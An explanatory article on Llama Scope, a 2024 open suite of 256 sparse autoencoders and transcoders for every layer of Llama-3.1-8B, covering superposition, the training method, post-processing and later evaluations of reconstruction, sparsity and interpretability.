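# Llama Scope: open sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B

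## Sparse autoencoders and what was publicly available before October 2024

Llama Scope is a collection of 256 sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that researchers use to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts they can try to interpret. The larger network is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose weights Meta has made public. The collection covers four places in each of the model's 32 layers, with two sizes of autoencoder for each place. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, with two partner institutes in Shanghai, released it in October 2024, and He, Shu and colleagues (2024) described it in the paper *Llama Scope*.

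### A transformer layer and its neurons

Text reaches Llama-3.1-8B as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. It gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes that vector through the 32 layers in turn. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately by way of thousands of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer as two additions. In slightly simpler notation, for layer $l$:

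$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{mid}}^{(l)})$$

Both parts add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

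Interpreting a language model by recording what each neuron responds to seldom works, although the method does work for some neurons in image models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an interpreter who sees it fire learns very little about the text. In 2024, most of the field took this as a reason to give up on single neurons, a view that later work has challenged.

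### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. He et al. break it into four assumptions. Decomposability means an activation vector is a combination of independent features, each understandable on its own. Linearity means each feature has its own direction, and the vector's size along that direction gives the concept's strength. Sparsity means only a few features are active at once. Overcompleteness means there are more features than dimensions, which for the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B means more than 4,096 features.

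Linearity and overcompleteness are compatible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular, though only $n$ can be exactly perpendicular, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The drawback is interference, which means that when one feature is active, any feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. If features are rarely active, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out most of the remaining noise.

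Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

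This is good evidence that superposition can happen, but much weaker evidence about large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. In 2024, He and colleagues acknowledged counterexamples to the linearity hypothesis but kept it as a useful framework, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Theorists now mostly ask narrower questions. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the main one is how wide a layer must be for its features to be read back out, and with what kind of decoder.

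### The basic autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a practical attempt at reading the features back. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ numbers, expands it into $F$ feature values, where $F$ is much larger than $D$, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from those values:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

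The first line is the encoder. It computes a score for every feature, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one vector per active feature, each scaled by that feature's value. Those vectors are the columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

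The left term penalizes reconstruction error. The right term, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity, so minimizing the loss leaves most features at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the L1 penalty relative to reconstruction error. The SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening its decoder columns to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each feature value in the penalty by the length of its decoder column.

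Recovering a long vector from a short one is impossible in general, and is feasible here only because the long vector is assumed to be sparse. Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues preferred the cruder SAE partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also reasoned that a very strong algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and so should be about as good at reading features out.

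The encoder shows which texts activate a feature, and how strongly. One feature that Templeton and colleagues found responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they trained the SAE only on text. The feature's decoder column shows what it adds to the reconstruction, and comparing columns shows which features lie close together. A label based on this evidence can still be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An automatic grader gives the explanation "fires on *stop*" a high score because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but the explanation is far too broad.

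As a side effect, the L1 penalty pushes all feature values down, including the ones that ought to be large. Two newer activation rules avoid this. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the K strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active features and drop the penalty. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps every feature whose value exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Llama Scope trains with a modified TopK and then converts the result to JumpReLU.

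A transcoder has the same two-matrix structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

### The large projects of 2024

Early work applied SAEs to small language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to try the method, and Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model until mid-2024, when three companies answered the question within about three months.

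| Model studied | Laboratory | Public weights | Where the SAEs sit | Features per SAE | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | No | Residual stream, middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | ReLU with L1 penalty |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | No | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Up to 16M | TopK |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Google DeepMind | Yes | Residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer; transcoders for 2B only | 16K to 131K at every layer, up to 1M at a few | JumpReLU |
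| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenMOSS | Yes | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoder at every layer | 32K, 128K | Modified TopK |

Anthropic and OpenAI trained very large SAEs. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported features for famous people, security flaws in code, sarcasm and deception. About 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features, of which 7% were dead by the same measure. Yet when they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

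The bigger problem for outsiders was access. Anyone could send text to Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 through the companies' services, but nobody outside the companies could run the models themselves, read their activations, or switch on a feature to see its effect. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for the much older GPT-2 small, and a viewer that let people look at the GPT-4 features but not experiment on them.

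With Gemma Scope, released in August 2024 (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), outsiders could download both the Gemma 2 models and their SAEs. The main release had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Llama Scope was the second open suite of this kind. It covered a widely used model from another family, added transcoders at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, and used SlimPajama, a public text dataset, for training, where Google had used in-house data.

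### Why one layer is not enough

An SAE at layer 20 can show that a feature is active there, but not where it came from. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier layers, so a researcher with a dictionary for each output can split the sum into named features and estimate how much each one contributed to the feature at layer 20.

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) argued for a dictionary on the token embeddings, every attention output and every MLP output. They argued that SAEs on the residual stream alone would not be enough, because each layer's SAE has its own set of directions, so one cannot simply subtract one layer's features from the next layer's to see what changed.

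Attention fits into this scheme fairly well. Once one knows how much each token attends to each other token, the rest of the computation is linear, so contributions add up. The MLP is harder to fit, since any path through it runs across thousands of nonlinear neurons. A researcher can measure on one sentence that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate some later feature. But according to Dunefsky and colleagues, who give this example, the researcher cannot tell from this whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether Polish ones always do.

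Transcoders get around this. If earlier feature $i$ has value $z_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$, and a later transcoder feature $j$ has encoder row $\mathbf{e}_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i \,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The product in brackets is a fixed number computed from the weights, so a link that is strong on one sentence is strong on every sentence. This is true of the transcoder, but it applies to the real model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP well. Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE, a difference too small to mean much.

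All of this requires a dictionary at every site, because any module without one leaves an unexplained term in the sum. Training dictionaries takes a lot of storage and computing power. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for one site in one layer required about 100 tebibytes of storage, and the Gemma Scope project took more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. Few university groups could do that. A finished SAE takes up far less space. The smaller ones in Llama Scope have about 270 million weights, or half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision.

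Besides reducing costs, sharing SAEs lets researchers refer to the same features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs twice on the same small model, changing only the random seed, and matched each feature in one set with its most similar partner in the other. The average correlation was 0.81. Two laboratories that train their own SAEs will therefore find similar but not identical features, and neither can look up the other's features by number. For this reason, Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped that Llama Scope would serve as a "common language".

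### The OpenMOSS team

OpenMOSS grew out of the natural language processing group at Fudan, under Xipeng Qiu. It lists among its achievements MOSS, one of the earliest open-source chat models in China. It now describes itself as a research group of the Shanghai Innovation Institution that works closely with Fudan. Zhengfu He leads its interpretability project. The project's publication list, on the page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software, has three entries before Llama Scope.

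The Othello paper came first, in February 2024. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a convenient test case because researchers know what the model should keep track of. The dictionaries contained features for the position of the current move and the state of particular squares, and they recovered every type of feature that earlier researchers had deliberately looked for and found. But to trace features through the MLPs, the team had to treat part of the nonlinear function as a constant.

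By May they had replaced that approximation with transcoders and moved to real text. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced several behaviours of GPT-2 small. For instance, one early feature is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature switches it on, a closing-bracket feature suppresses it, and most of the effect passes through a single attention head. However, whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct entered the calculation as uninterpreted error terms. The method removed these terms before looking for a circuit, although other work had found that they help the model's performance.

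*Towards Universality*, published in the same month as Llama Scope, tested whether models with different architectures learn similar features. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. On a million tokens of text, the average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds. The pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as punctuation marks or word endings, while more abstract features matched less closely.

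None of these studies involved a language model with more than 160 million parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about fifty times as many.

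## How the 256 autoencoders were trained

The 256 autoencoders cover every combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. He and colleagues name each one by its layer, its site and its expansion factor, which is the number of features divided by the model's hidden size of 4,096. R stands for the residual stream after the layer's MLP, A for the attention output, M for the MLP output and TC for the transcoder. L15R-8x is therefore the smaller residual-stream autoencoder at layer 15. Layer numbers start at 0, as in TransformerLens, the software library the team used to read activations, so layer 15 is the sixteenth layer.

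An 8x SAE has 32,768 features and a 32x SAE has 131,072. With 128 of each, the suite has 20,971,520 features. Each feature has an encoder row and a decoder column of 4,096 numbers each, so an 8x SAE has about 268 million weights and a 32x SAE about 1.07 billion. All 256 together have about 172 billion weights, roughly 21 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The suite was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification, though He and colleagues advise against using the 32x attention SAEs, in which many features are inactive.

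### Training data

The team trained the autoencoders on activations from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The text came from SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, the entry for L4R-8x on the SAE feature browser Neuronpedia, lists a context size of 1,024 tokens and the data type bfloat16. The team cut each document off after 1,024 tokens, although the model can process about 128,000. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format that covers a very wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits.

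The team also excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document. In many transformers, the activation at the start token is far larger than at any other token. The training loss squares the reconstruction error, so a few of these large activations could dominate the loss.

OpenMOSS's code repository, *Language Model SAEs*, includes a script for retraining any SAE in the suite. The lower rows of this table come from the script's settings, which include a batch size of 2,048 tokens.

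| | 8x | 32x |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Weights | 268 million | 1.07 billion |
| Size at 16 bits per weight | 0.54 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Training tokens | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
| Training steps | 390,625 | 781,250 |

Even 1.6 billion tokens is only about 0.25% of SlimPajama, but that is probably not a serious problem. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, a guide to the team's later software, recommends a 3-billion-token subset as typically sufficient and advises that the choice of text often has little effect. With 50 features active per token, the average feature is active during training about 1.2 million times in an 8x SAE and about 610,000 times in a 32x SAE, because the team doubled the amount of text but quadrupled the number of features.

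The script also has settings for a 128x SAE with 524,288 features, but the suite doesn't include one. Repeating the training exactly would take some work, because the script calls a training program that was no longer in the repository's examples folder by September 2025. By then, the repository's front page also carried a warning that its examples were outdated.

### Initialisation and scaling

L7R-32x started training with every decoder column at a length of 0.5, the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, and all biases at zero. Each feature's encoder and decoder directions were therefore the same at first. Gao and colleagues had found that initializing the encoder this way leaves fewer dead features. The right starting length depends on the data, and OpenMOSS now recommends trying several and keeping the one with the lowest initial reconstruction error.

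The activations also need scaling, because their typical size differs between layers and sites. A learning rate that suits one layer might be far too high or too low for another. For each site, the team measured the average length $\bar{n}$ of the activation vectors and multiplied every vector by a constant:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = s\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\bar{n}}$$

$D$ is 4,096, so the scaled vectors have an average length of 64, and their entries have a typical size of about 1. For L7R-32x, $\bar{n}$ is about 5.91 and $s$ is about 10.8. Stevens, in practical notes on training SAEs, recommends the same scaling so that settings carry over between models of different sizes. Since $s$ is the same for every token at a site, the scaling preserves the vectors' relative lengths. The team's example for Pythia-160M instead scales each token separately, which discards the relative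 lengths.

### The modified TopK rule

Llama Scope ranks features by the length of the vector each one adds to the reconstruction. A feature $i$ with value $z_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{d}_i$ adds $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$, which has length $z_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$. Ordinary TopK ranks features by $z_i$ alone, which leaves out the length of the decoder column.

Suppose three features have values 3, 2 and 1, their decoder columns have lengths 0.5, 1 and 1.2, and K is 1. Ordinary TopK keeps the first feature because it has the largest value. The modified rule multiplies each value by its column length, which gives 1.5, 2 and 1.2, so it keeps the second feature.

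If the three columns are perpendicular and their contributions add up exactly to the target, keeping the first feature leaves a squared error of $2^2 + 1.2^2 = 5.44$. Keeping the second leaves $1.5^2 + 1.2^2 = 3.69$. Real decoder columns overlap, so the longest contribution isn't always the best one to keep, but length is a more sensible criterion than the raw value. Doubling a feature's encoder row and bias and halving its decoder column doesn't change what it contributes. Ordinary TopK would still rank the feature higher after this change, while the modified rule would rank it the same.

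Templeton and colleagues weighted the L1 penalty by column length for the same reason. Another solution is to keep every column at length 1 throughout training. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary and standardises them afterwards.

The team compared the modified rule with ordinary TopK but suspected a bug in their TopK baseline, so it is unclear whether the modified rule produces better SAEs. The case for the rule is therefore based on the argument above.

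### Lowering K during training

K, the number of active features per token, started at 4,096, the same as the number of dimensions in the model's activations, and fell to its target of 50 over the first 10% of training steps. The team called this K-annealing. For a 32x SAE, the decrease took 78,125 steps.

Starting with a large K probably helps because more features get trained early on. A feature that TopK sets to zero has no effect on the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights. In an 8x SAE, each token trains only about 0.15% of the features at K = 50, but up to 12.5% at K = 4,096. A feature that starts out pointing in a useless direction therefore has many more chances to improve before K falls to 50.

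In the team's comparison, SAEs trained with K-annealing converged faster than those trained with a fixed K, but reached the same loss. OpenMOSS still offers K-annealing in its later software, where K can decrease linearly or exponentially.

The retraining script sets the learning rate at 0.0008 for both widths. Labs differ on whether and how to change this rate during training. According to Stevens, Anthropic lowers it linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI does not lower it at all, and Google raises it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. OpenMOSS uses a warm-up followed by a constant rate in its Pythia-160M example. The Llama Scope script also caps the overall size of the gradient at 0.001, far below the 1 that Anthropic recommends. This may not slow training much, because Adam, the optimizer almost everyone uses for SAEs, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.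 A low cap therefore mainly stops an unusual batch from having an outsized effect.

### Processing after training

At the end of training, each SAE takes scaled activations as input, has decoder columns of different lengths and uses TopK. The team changed all three to make the SAEs easier to use.

To undo the scaling, one can move the constant $s$ into the weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so for a feature with encoder row $\mathbf{e}_i$ and bias $b_i$:

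$$\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot s\mathbf{x} + b_i) = s\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + \frac{b_i}{s}\right)$$

Dividing the encoder bias by $s$ therefore gives a feature that works on the original activation $\mathbf{x}$, with values smaller by a factor of $s$. The original SAE reconstructed $s\mathbf{x}$, so its output also needs dividing by $s$. The smaller feature values already do this for every term except the decoder bias, which must be divided by $s$ separately. A transcoder's input and output have different average lengths, so it needs two constants, $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$. Converting it means dividing the encoder bias by $s_{\text{in}}$ and the decoder bias by $s_{\text{out}}$, and multiplying each decoder column by $s_{\text{in}}/s_{\text{out}}$.

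The same property of ReLU makes it possible to give every decoder column a length of 1. For each feature, one multiplies the encoder row and bias by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ and divides the decoder column by it:

$$z_i' = z_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

The product $z_i'\mathbf{d}_i'$ equals $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so the reconstruction stays the same. The three features in the earlier example now have values 1.5, 2 and 1.2, and ordinary TopK picks the second. A feature's value is now also the length of the vector it adds, so researchers can compare values across features in the same SAE.

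The last step, unlike these two, changes what the SAE computes. The team replaced TopK with JumpReLU and chose its threshold $\theta$ so that an average of K features per token would pass. Each SAE has a single threshold, about 0.169 in L7R-32x, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues had learned a separate one for each feature.

Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the values of all the others. A feature with a value of 0.3 would be active on a token where 40 features have higher values, but inactive on a token where 60 do. Someone studying that feature would have to compute all 32,768 values to know whether it was active. With a threshold, they would need only the feature's own value, which can be computed from one encoder row.

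The team trained the weights under one rule and then used them under another, which risked a mismatch. In their tests, JumpReLU performed almost identically to TopK, so the mismatch seems to do little harm. Training with JumpReLU from the start would have avoided it, but that was difficult in 2024. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a later post by a practitioner, describes the original method as very hard to get working and estimates that it needed about 2 billion tokens, more than any SAE in Llama Scope used. OpenMOSS now recommends a compromise, BatchTopK, which keeps the highest values across a batch of tokens. During training, this fixes the average number of active features but lets the number vary between tokens. A threshold can replace BatchTopK afterwards, much as it replaced TopK in Llama Scope.

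### Generating the activations

The largest practical problem was the volume of activations. The team estimated that a token takes 2 bytes as text. Its activation vector takes 8,192 bytes, because it has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each. Saving even one vector per token to disk before training would therefore take about 4,096 times as much space as the text.

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B during training and discarded the activations after use rather than storing them. They estimated that this avoided roughly 2 terabytes of storage. The token counts in the retraining script imply a larger saving, since 800 million vectors take about 6.6 terabytes and 1.6 billion take about 13.1. Those figures are for one site in one layer. Storing activations for 1.6 billion tokens at all four sites in all 32 layers would take about 1.7 petabytes.

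Tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, and a batch of 2,048 consecutive tokens could come from as few as two documents. To mix documents within each batch, the team collected activations in a buffer, shuffled them and drew each batch at random. As training used up the activations, Llama processed more text to refill the buffer. The script sets the buffer at 500,000 tokens, which is about 490 full-length documents and takes up about 4 gigabytes.

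When training on several GPUs, the team distributed Llama and the SAE differently, an arrangement they call mixed parallelism. Every GPU held a complete copy of Llama and processed different text, which needs little coordination because Llama's weights never change. If every GPU also held a full copy of the SAE, whose weights are being trained, the GPUs would have to combine their gradients after each batch. Those gradients take up about 2.1 gigabytes for a 32x SAE at 16 bits per number. So the team split the SAE by feature, and each GPU stored and trained its own share. The GPUs then had to exchange activations, partial reconstructions, and the information needed to find the overall top K. The reconstructions for a batch of 2,048 tokens take up only about 17 megabytes.

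According to the team, a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, is enough to train one of these SAEs. The script uses one GPU for either width and two only for the unreleased 128x size. The memory requirements make this plausible. Llama takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a 32x SAE with its gradients and Adam's two running averages takes about 17 gigabytes even at 32 bits per value. An A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes.

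Generating activations during training, instead of saving them to disk, means repeating the computation for every run. Running a token through all of Llama takes about 16 billion arithmetic operations, whereas training an 8x SAE on it takes about 1.6 billion. In OpenMOSS's measurements for Pythia-160M, training an 8x SAE on 800 million tokens takes about 6 hours when the model generates activations along the way, and about 30 minutes when they are already on disk, where they take up 1.2 terabytes. EleutherAI, a research group that has trained its own SAEs for Llama 3 8B, also generates activations during training in its SAE library, which makes repeat runs slower but requires almost no storage.

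Training each of the 256 SAEs separately, as the script does, means running about 307 billion tokens through Llama in total. A team with 1.7 petabytes of disk space could have run 1.6 billion tokens through Llama once, saved the activations, and reused them for every SAE.

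## What tests of the autoencoders found, 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues tested how accurately the autoencoders rebuild activations, how interpretable their features are, and whether they still work on longer texts and on a fine-tuned version of Llama. Most of the results were good, but later work, some of it by the same team, gives reasons to treat several of them more cautiously.

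### Reconstruction

The team measured reconstruction on 50 million tokens of text that they had kept out of training. Their main score was explained variance, which they defined as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The name "explained variance" is slightly misleading, because that measure normally divides the error by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean activation. The team's formula divides by the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ instead, which gives a higher score whenever the mean is large. If the mean accounts for half of the squared length, an SAE that ignored the text and always produced the mean would score about 0.5 by the team's formula and 0 by the usual one. The difference matters little when comparing two SAEs at the same site and layer, since both have the same denominator,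 but it makes comparisons between sites less reliable.

Llama Scope compared its TopK SAEs with standard L1-penalty ones. TopK cut L0, the average number of features active per token, from about 150 to 50, and the reconstructions were as good or better. The 32x SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the 8x ones. SAEs trained on the residual stream did better than those trained at the other three sites, though a large mean can distort this kind of comparison.

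### Whether 50 active features are enough

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that getting the same accuracy from a third as many active features may not be an improvement, because an SAE with too low an L0 can reconstruct well by learning the wrong features.

One test used artificial activations made from 50 known concepts, each with its own direction. An average of 11 concepts were present at a time, and some tended to occur together. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 concepts, while one trained with an L0 of 5 learned features that mixed several concepts. Another SAE, built by hand with the correct dictionary and also limited to 5 active features, had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would therefore have favored the wrong dictionary.

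A smaller example from the same paper shows why this happens. Suppose concept A is present alone 40% of the time, A and B are present together 40% of the time, and neither is present the rest of the time. Both have strength 1, and only one feature can be active. A feature that points exactly at A makes no error when A is alone but misses B completely when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A feature that mixes A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2 is slightly wrong in both cases, but its average squared error is 0.15. Training minimizes this error, so it produces the mixture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the same happens with any number of concepts when K is too low, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

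Concepts that rarely occur together are also a problem, because the feature for each one picks up a negative amount of the other. A feature for French poetry, for example, might contain a small amount of "not Harry Potter", which makes little sense.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their own SAEs, with 32,768 features each, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and did not test Llama Scope by name. The features were most useful for detecting known concepts in text when L0 was around 200. Most of the open SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100. They used BatchTopK and expect ordinary TopK to behave the same way because the two rules are so similar.

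It is reasonable to infer that this applies to Llama Scope. Llama-3.1-8B is larger than either model tested, and it would be surprising if it represented only a quarter as many concepts per token as those models do. The best L0 also depends on the number of features, and in the artificial data it was lower for narrow SAEs. So an L0 of 50 is probably too low, more clearly for the 32x SAEs than for the 8x ones.

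Starting training with a high K and lowering it, as K-annealing does, seems harmless, but the final K still has to be right. In the artificial data, an SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to the correct value of 11 still learned the right features, whereas one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. Llama Scope users can't easily check whether the final K is right, because the suite has only one sparsity level for each site and width.

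### Interpretability scores

To test interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the texts that most strongly activated each of 768 features and score how clear a pattern it found, from 1 to 5. About 10% of the features were uninterpretable. The scores for TopK and standard SAEs did not differ significantly.

The standard SAEs had about three times as many active features and were no clearer, but this is weak evidence against the worry about L0 because the test is not well suited to finding mixed features. A feature that is mostly concept A with a little of concept B will be most active on texts about A, and those are the texts GPT-4o saw. Concept B would show up mainly at weaker activations, which the test left out.

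The average also gives every feature the same weight, even though some account for far more of the activity than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total feature activity on an input, in hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activity, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates of each other. Llama Scope is not among the public collections that Zhang and Wang name. If the pattern holds for Llama Scope too, uninterpretable features make up more than 10% of what a researcher sees on a typical token.

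### Longer texts and the Instruct model

The team had cut off every training document at 1,024 tokens, so they also tested the SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. Reconstruction error rose by 12%, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 can change because the finished SAEs use a threshold instead of TopK. The loss is modest, considering that seven eighths of the tokens came later in a document than any the SAEs were trained on. Llama-3.1-8B can process texts about 16 times longer than these, and the test is only weak evidence of how the SAEs would perform on those.

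The team tested the SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version most Llama users use, because SAEs that worked only on the base model would be of little use for studying, for example, how a chatbot refuses a request. They measured the Delta LM loss, which is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. For L15R-32x, it was 0.090 on the Instruct model and 0.162 on the base model. Assuming the loss is in the usual units, the model gave the correct next token about 9% less probability on average in the Instruct test and about 15% less in the base test. Layer 31, the last layer, was the exception to this pattern.

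The lower figure supports the claim that the SAE doesn't break down on the Instruct model at layer 15, but it doesn't show that the SAE fits the Instruct model better than the model it was trained on. Delta LM loss is the rise from each model's own loss with its activations intact, and the two models start from different losses. If a model already predicts a text badly, damaging an activation may raise its loss less.

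### What the wider autoencoders add

Wider SAEs trained on the same activations often show feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a feature for base64 text that split into three in a larger SAE, including one for digits and one for letters. It matters to users of Llama Scope whether the 32x SAEs only split the same concepts more finely or also find concepts that the 8x SAEs miss.

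He and colleagues looked into this with a case study of 36 features about threats to humanity. They compared the features' decoder columns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two columns that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated columns overlap a little by chance, so the team needed to know how much overlap chance could produce. They used the bound

$$\sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

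where $F$ is the number of features and $D$ is 4,096. This comes to 0.174 for an 8x SAE and 0.186 for a 32x SAE.

The bound is very conservative. For two random directions, the probability that their cosine similarity exceeds $t$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-Dt^2/2}$. At the bound, this equals $2/F^6$. There are about $F^2/2$ pairs of features, so the chance that at least one random pair exceeds the bound is less than $1/F^4$. The largest cosine similarity among 32,768 random directions would be about 0.1. Features whose similarity exceeds the bound are therefore almost certainly related, though some pairs below it may be related too.

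The team found one of these features, for Brexit, only in the wider SAE, and took it as a sign that widening an SAE can uncover new features. A single case can show that this sometimes happens, but not how often. The 8x SAE might also still represent Brexit by activating several broader features at once, such as ones for Britain, the European Union and referendums.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished these possibilities by adding one feature at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checking whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and the combined SAE counted it twice. Features whose decoder columns had no close match in the smaller SAE tended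 to improve the reconstruction.

The tests used GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. A GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. So wider SAEs do find new features, as the Brexit case suggests.

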